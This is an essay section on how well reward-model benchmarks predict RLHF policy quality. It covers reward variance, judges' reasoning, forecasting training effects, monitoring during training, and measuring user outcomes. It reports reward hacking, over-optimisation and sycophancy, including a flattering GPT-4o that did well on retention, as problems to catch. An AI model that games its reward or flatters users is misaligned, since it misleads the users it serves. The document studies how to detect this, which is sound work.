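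### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy are separate matters, and that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. Developers would still like to use benchmark accuracy to predict how a policy will turn out, because scoring a benchmark takes far less compute than training a policy.

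Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine reward models with real users. They sampled 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each reward model scored the replies, and the researchers turned its scores into preference pairs and used them to train a copy of the Llama model by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the trained models and three models without this training.

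Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. Among these reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, did better, with a correlation of 0.77, and its best single predictor was accuracy on an earlier set of 16,038 Arena votes. But with only nine models, the usual 95% interval around that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

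Using Arena votes to predict Arena votes is also somewhat circular. If voters like a cheerful tone, a reward model that favors that tone will do well on both sets of votes. When Frick and colleagues corrected for the style of the replies, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with tests of correctness did not change. A developer who cares more about usefulness than votes has some reason to give the correctness tests more weight than the headline correlation suggests.

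How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 replies on seven tests, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose. Liu and colleagues likewise found that reward models with higher scores on RM-Bench gave larger gains in mathematics and programming when used to pick the best of several replies.

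Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning and found that benchmark scores were much less closely related to the results. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model rather than simply download the model.

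### Why accuracy is not enough

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the replies, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study these gaps through reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own replies to a prompt. If all the likely replies score about the same, training hardly changes the policy at each step, even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound scales as variance^(−1/3), so it doubles when the variance is eight times smaller.

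They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. One of the training signals ranked every reply exactly as ArmoRM did but with compressed gaps. The true reward rose more slowly under this signal than under less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true reward had these correlations with properties of the reward models:

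| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own replies | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on replies from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures are partly due to the artificial signal, which combined perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, inaccurate reward models were more likely to produce reward hacking.

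High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good either. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but its poor accuracy kept the true reward from rising as much. Tone can produce this kind of variance. If a policy writes the four plant replies equally often, warmth accounts for 72% of the variance in the invented scores, and the policy would learn quickly but mostly about warmth.

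In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each. They proposed a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a misranking as an error if the worse reply still scores below the policy's average, since training seldom makes such a reply more common. This measure usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

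When a judge writes out its reasons, they can be checked along with its verdicts. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two such judges had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose. The second judge had more often picked the right reply for a bad reason. For example, when a user says they froze during a presentation, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points, and a policy trained on that verdict may learn to write bullet points.

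Across the judges that Lai and colleagues compared, ordinary accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. I think these figures are promising but not settled, because they come from only about seven judges. Soundness also depended on the judgment of one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reason matched them. The check can't be used on a conventional reward model, which outputs only a number.

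### The same signal with different policies

Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one policy was not the best for another. The plant scores show how this can happen. The table shows the results of applying the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to three starting models, each of which gives a useful reply half the time.

| What the starting model writes | Useful replies before training | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
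|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds equally often | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 45% plain and useful, 45% warm and empty, 5% of each other kind | 50% | 45% | 94% |
| Half plain and useful, half warm and empty | 50% | 35% | 5% |

The reward model misranks the same pair in every row, but the error does no visible harm to the first policy and ruins the third. The third policy never writes a reply that is both warm and useful, so it can gain reward only by writing replies with less substance. The second policy occasionally writes replies that are both warm and useful, and these get the top score. Gentle training makes this policy less useful, while strong training shifts it toward those rare replies.

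That recovery may not happen in practice, because the formula describes the end point of ideal training. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of policy, training can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a fairly high-scoring reply if the policy already produces it often and the best reply is rare. The warm, empty reply in the second row fits that description.

A developer can estimate the first effect of a reward without any training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, do this for changes to a reward model. They sample 16 replies per prompt from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and calculate how each feature of the replies covaries with the change in score within each prompt. A positive covariance predicts that the feature will become more common. For a new reward,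 the same calculation uses the reward's score instead of the change in score. In the table, the covariance of usefulness with the reward is +0.125 for the first policy, −0.035 for the second and −0.075 for the third. These signs match the direction of the results at β = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues fixed their forecasts of how training would change headings and bold text, lists, closing summaries, lists of resources, and length before 54 training runs on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes in formatting and content where they agreed across starting policies, and they explained 82% of the variation in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. When the researchers swapped in three better reward models, as a developer might, forecasts with the same settings explained 66%. They did not test tone, but a developer could apply the same method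 by labelling sampled replies for warmth and usefulness.

The forecasts were less reliable for over-optimisation. The researchers measured the gap between the training reward and a second reward from stronger reward models, and forecast which edits would widen it. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of six edits closely matched the actual one (a rank correlation of 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the ranking had largely reversed (−0.77), so a developer who stopped each trial after 30 steps would have chosen badly. The order of the three replacement reward models did not reverse, so short trials aren't always misleading, but a developer can't tell in advance which ones will be.

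### Checks during training

A second reward like the one in that experiment is also a standard check during training. The policy never trains on it, so if the training reward keeps rising while the second one stalls or falls, the policy has probably started to exploit a flaw in the training reward. The second reward can't reveal a bias toward warmth that both rewards share, and the gold model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues has the same limit. A rubric written by plant experts would therefore be a better second measure than another model of raters' preferences.

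A developer can catch changes that a second score misses by plotting the sentiment of replies, their length and the share that end in a follow-up question next to the reward. Meta's trial showed that a drop in questions can be good or bad, so when one of these measures changes, the developer needs to read replies to tell which it is. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence from the starting policy too, because the late surprises in their runs were largest where the policy had moved furthest from it. They also suggest repeating the covariance calculation partway through training, since the policy's replies, and therefore its incentives, will have changed.

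Results need to be separated by subject. In the study by Lai and colleagues, one policy's score rose from 72.8 to 84.3 on WildBench, a test of general chat, but fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on a set of competition mathematics problems. For tone, I would at least separate prompts where the right answer is bad news, because a pleasant reply and a useful one are most likely to differ there.

Training several policies with different weights on a doubtful signal shows how that signal changes behavior. Meta did this with a signal that predicted heart reactions, and farewells became more common with each increase in weight. Varying the KL penalty is less informative in a short run. Wang and colleagues tried three values of the penalty coefficient β and found that formatting changed about equally fast at all three over the first 30 training steps, though the eventual change was nearly twice as large at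 the lowest value as at the highest.

Someone still has to read the replies, because a program can count a habit only after a person has thought to look for it. But a moderate change is hard to notice by reading alone. About 0.7% of replies from Meta's baseline contained "bye", against 2.8% from the most aggressive version. A person reading 100 replies from each would expect about one farewell from the baseline and three from the other, while a program checking 10,000 from each would count roughly 70 and 280. Reading is more productive when the replies are chosen deliberately, such as the highest-scoring ones and those on which the training reward and the second measure disagree most.

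These checks usually decide which version of the policy the developer keeps. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, trained a policy against a public reward model with a length penalty and released the version from iteration 29. If a developer picks the version that does best on the second measure, that measure is no longer independent, and the final test needs prompts and judges that were not used to choose it.

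### Measuring whether users are better off

None of these studies measured whether people solved their problems. Frick and colleagues came closest, using votes that users cast right after reading two replies. A direct test would randomly assign users to the old policy or the new one and compare their outcomes, though it is difficult to choose which outcomes to compare.

Task completion is the measure closest to the definition of helpfulness. For the plant, it would mean that new leaves come in green. Some plants recover whatever their owners do, which does not bias a randomised comparison but makes the difference smaller and harder to detect. A developer would need about 1,500 users in each group to reliably distinguish a recovery rate of 65% from one of 60%. A bigger problem is that completing the task may be a mistake. The café owner who signs a lease he can't afford has done what he set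 out to do, so a measure of completion would give a higher score to the reply that encouraged him.

Expert grading is faster than waiting to see how the plant does, because a horticulturist can see at once that the cheerful reply contains no diagnosis. But she doesn't see the user, so she may give high marks to a thorough reply that a beginner can't follow. Her general impression of a reply could also affect her marks for accuracy, as happened with the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Rewriting the replies in one tone before she grades the content would reduce that risk, and a separate grade for the original wording would still give credit for warmth where it helps.

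A rating two weeks later lets the user take the outcome into account, which a thumbs-up can't do. The main weakness is that most people won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 70% of plants recover after useful replies and 40% after empty ones, and that 30% of owners whose plants recovered answer the survey, but only 10% of the others do. The recovery rates among respondents would then be 88% and 67%. The survey would show a gap of 21 points instead of 30, and it would make the empty replies look much better than they were. Users may also credit or blame the chatbot for results that the weather caused.

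A company can measure retention, the share of users who come back, across all its users, but it is the measure I trust least for validating a reward signal. A user who got help saving a plant may have no reason to return, while one who enjoyed being praised may come back the next day. In OpenAI's A/B tests, the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on this kind of measure. A fall in retention is still worth investigating.

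For the plant question, I would have experts grade replies from both policies before release. Two weeks later, I would ask a random sample of users what had happened to the plant. I wouldn't ask how they liked the reply, because its tone would affect their answers.
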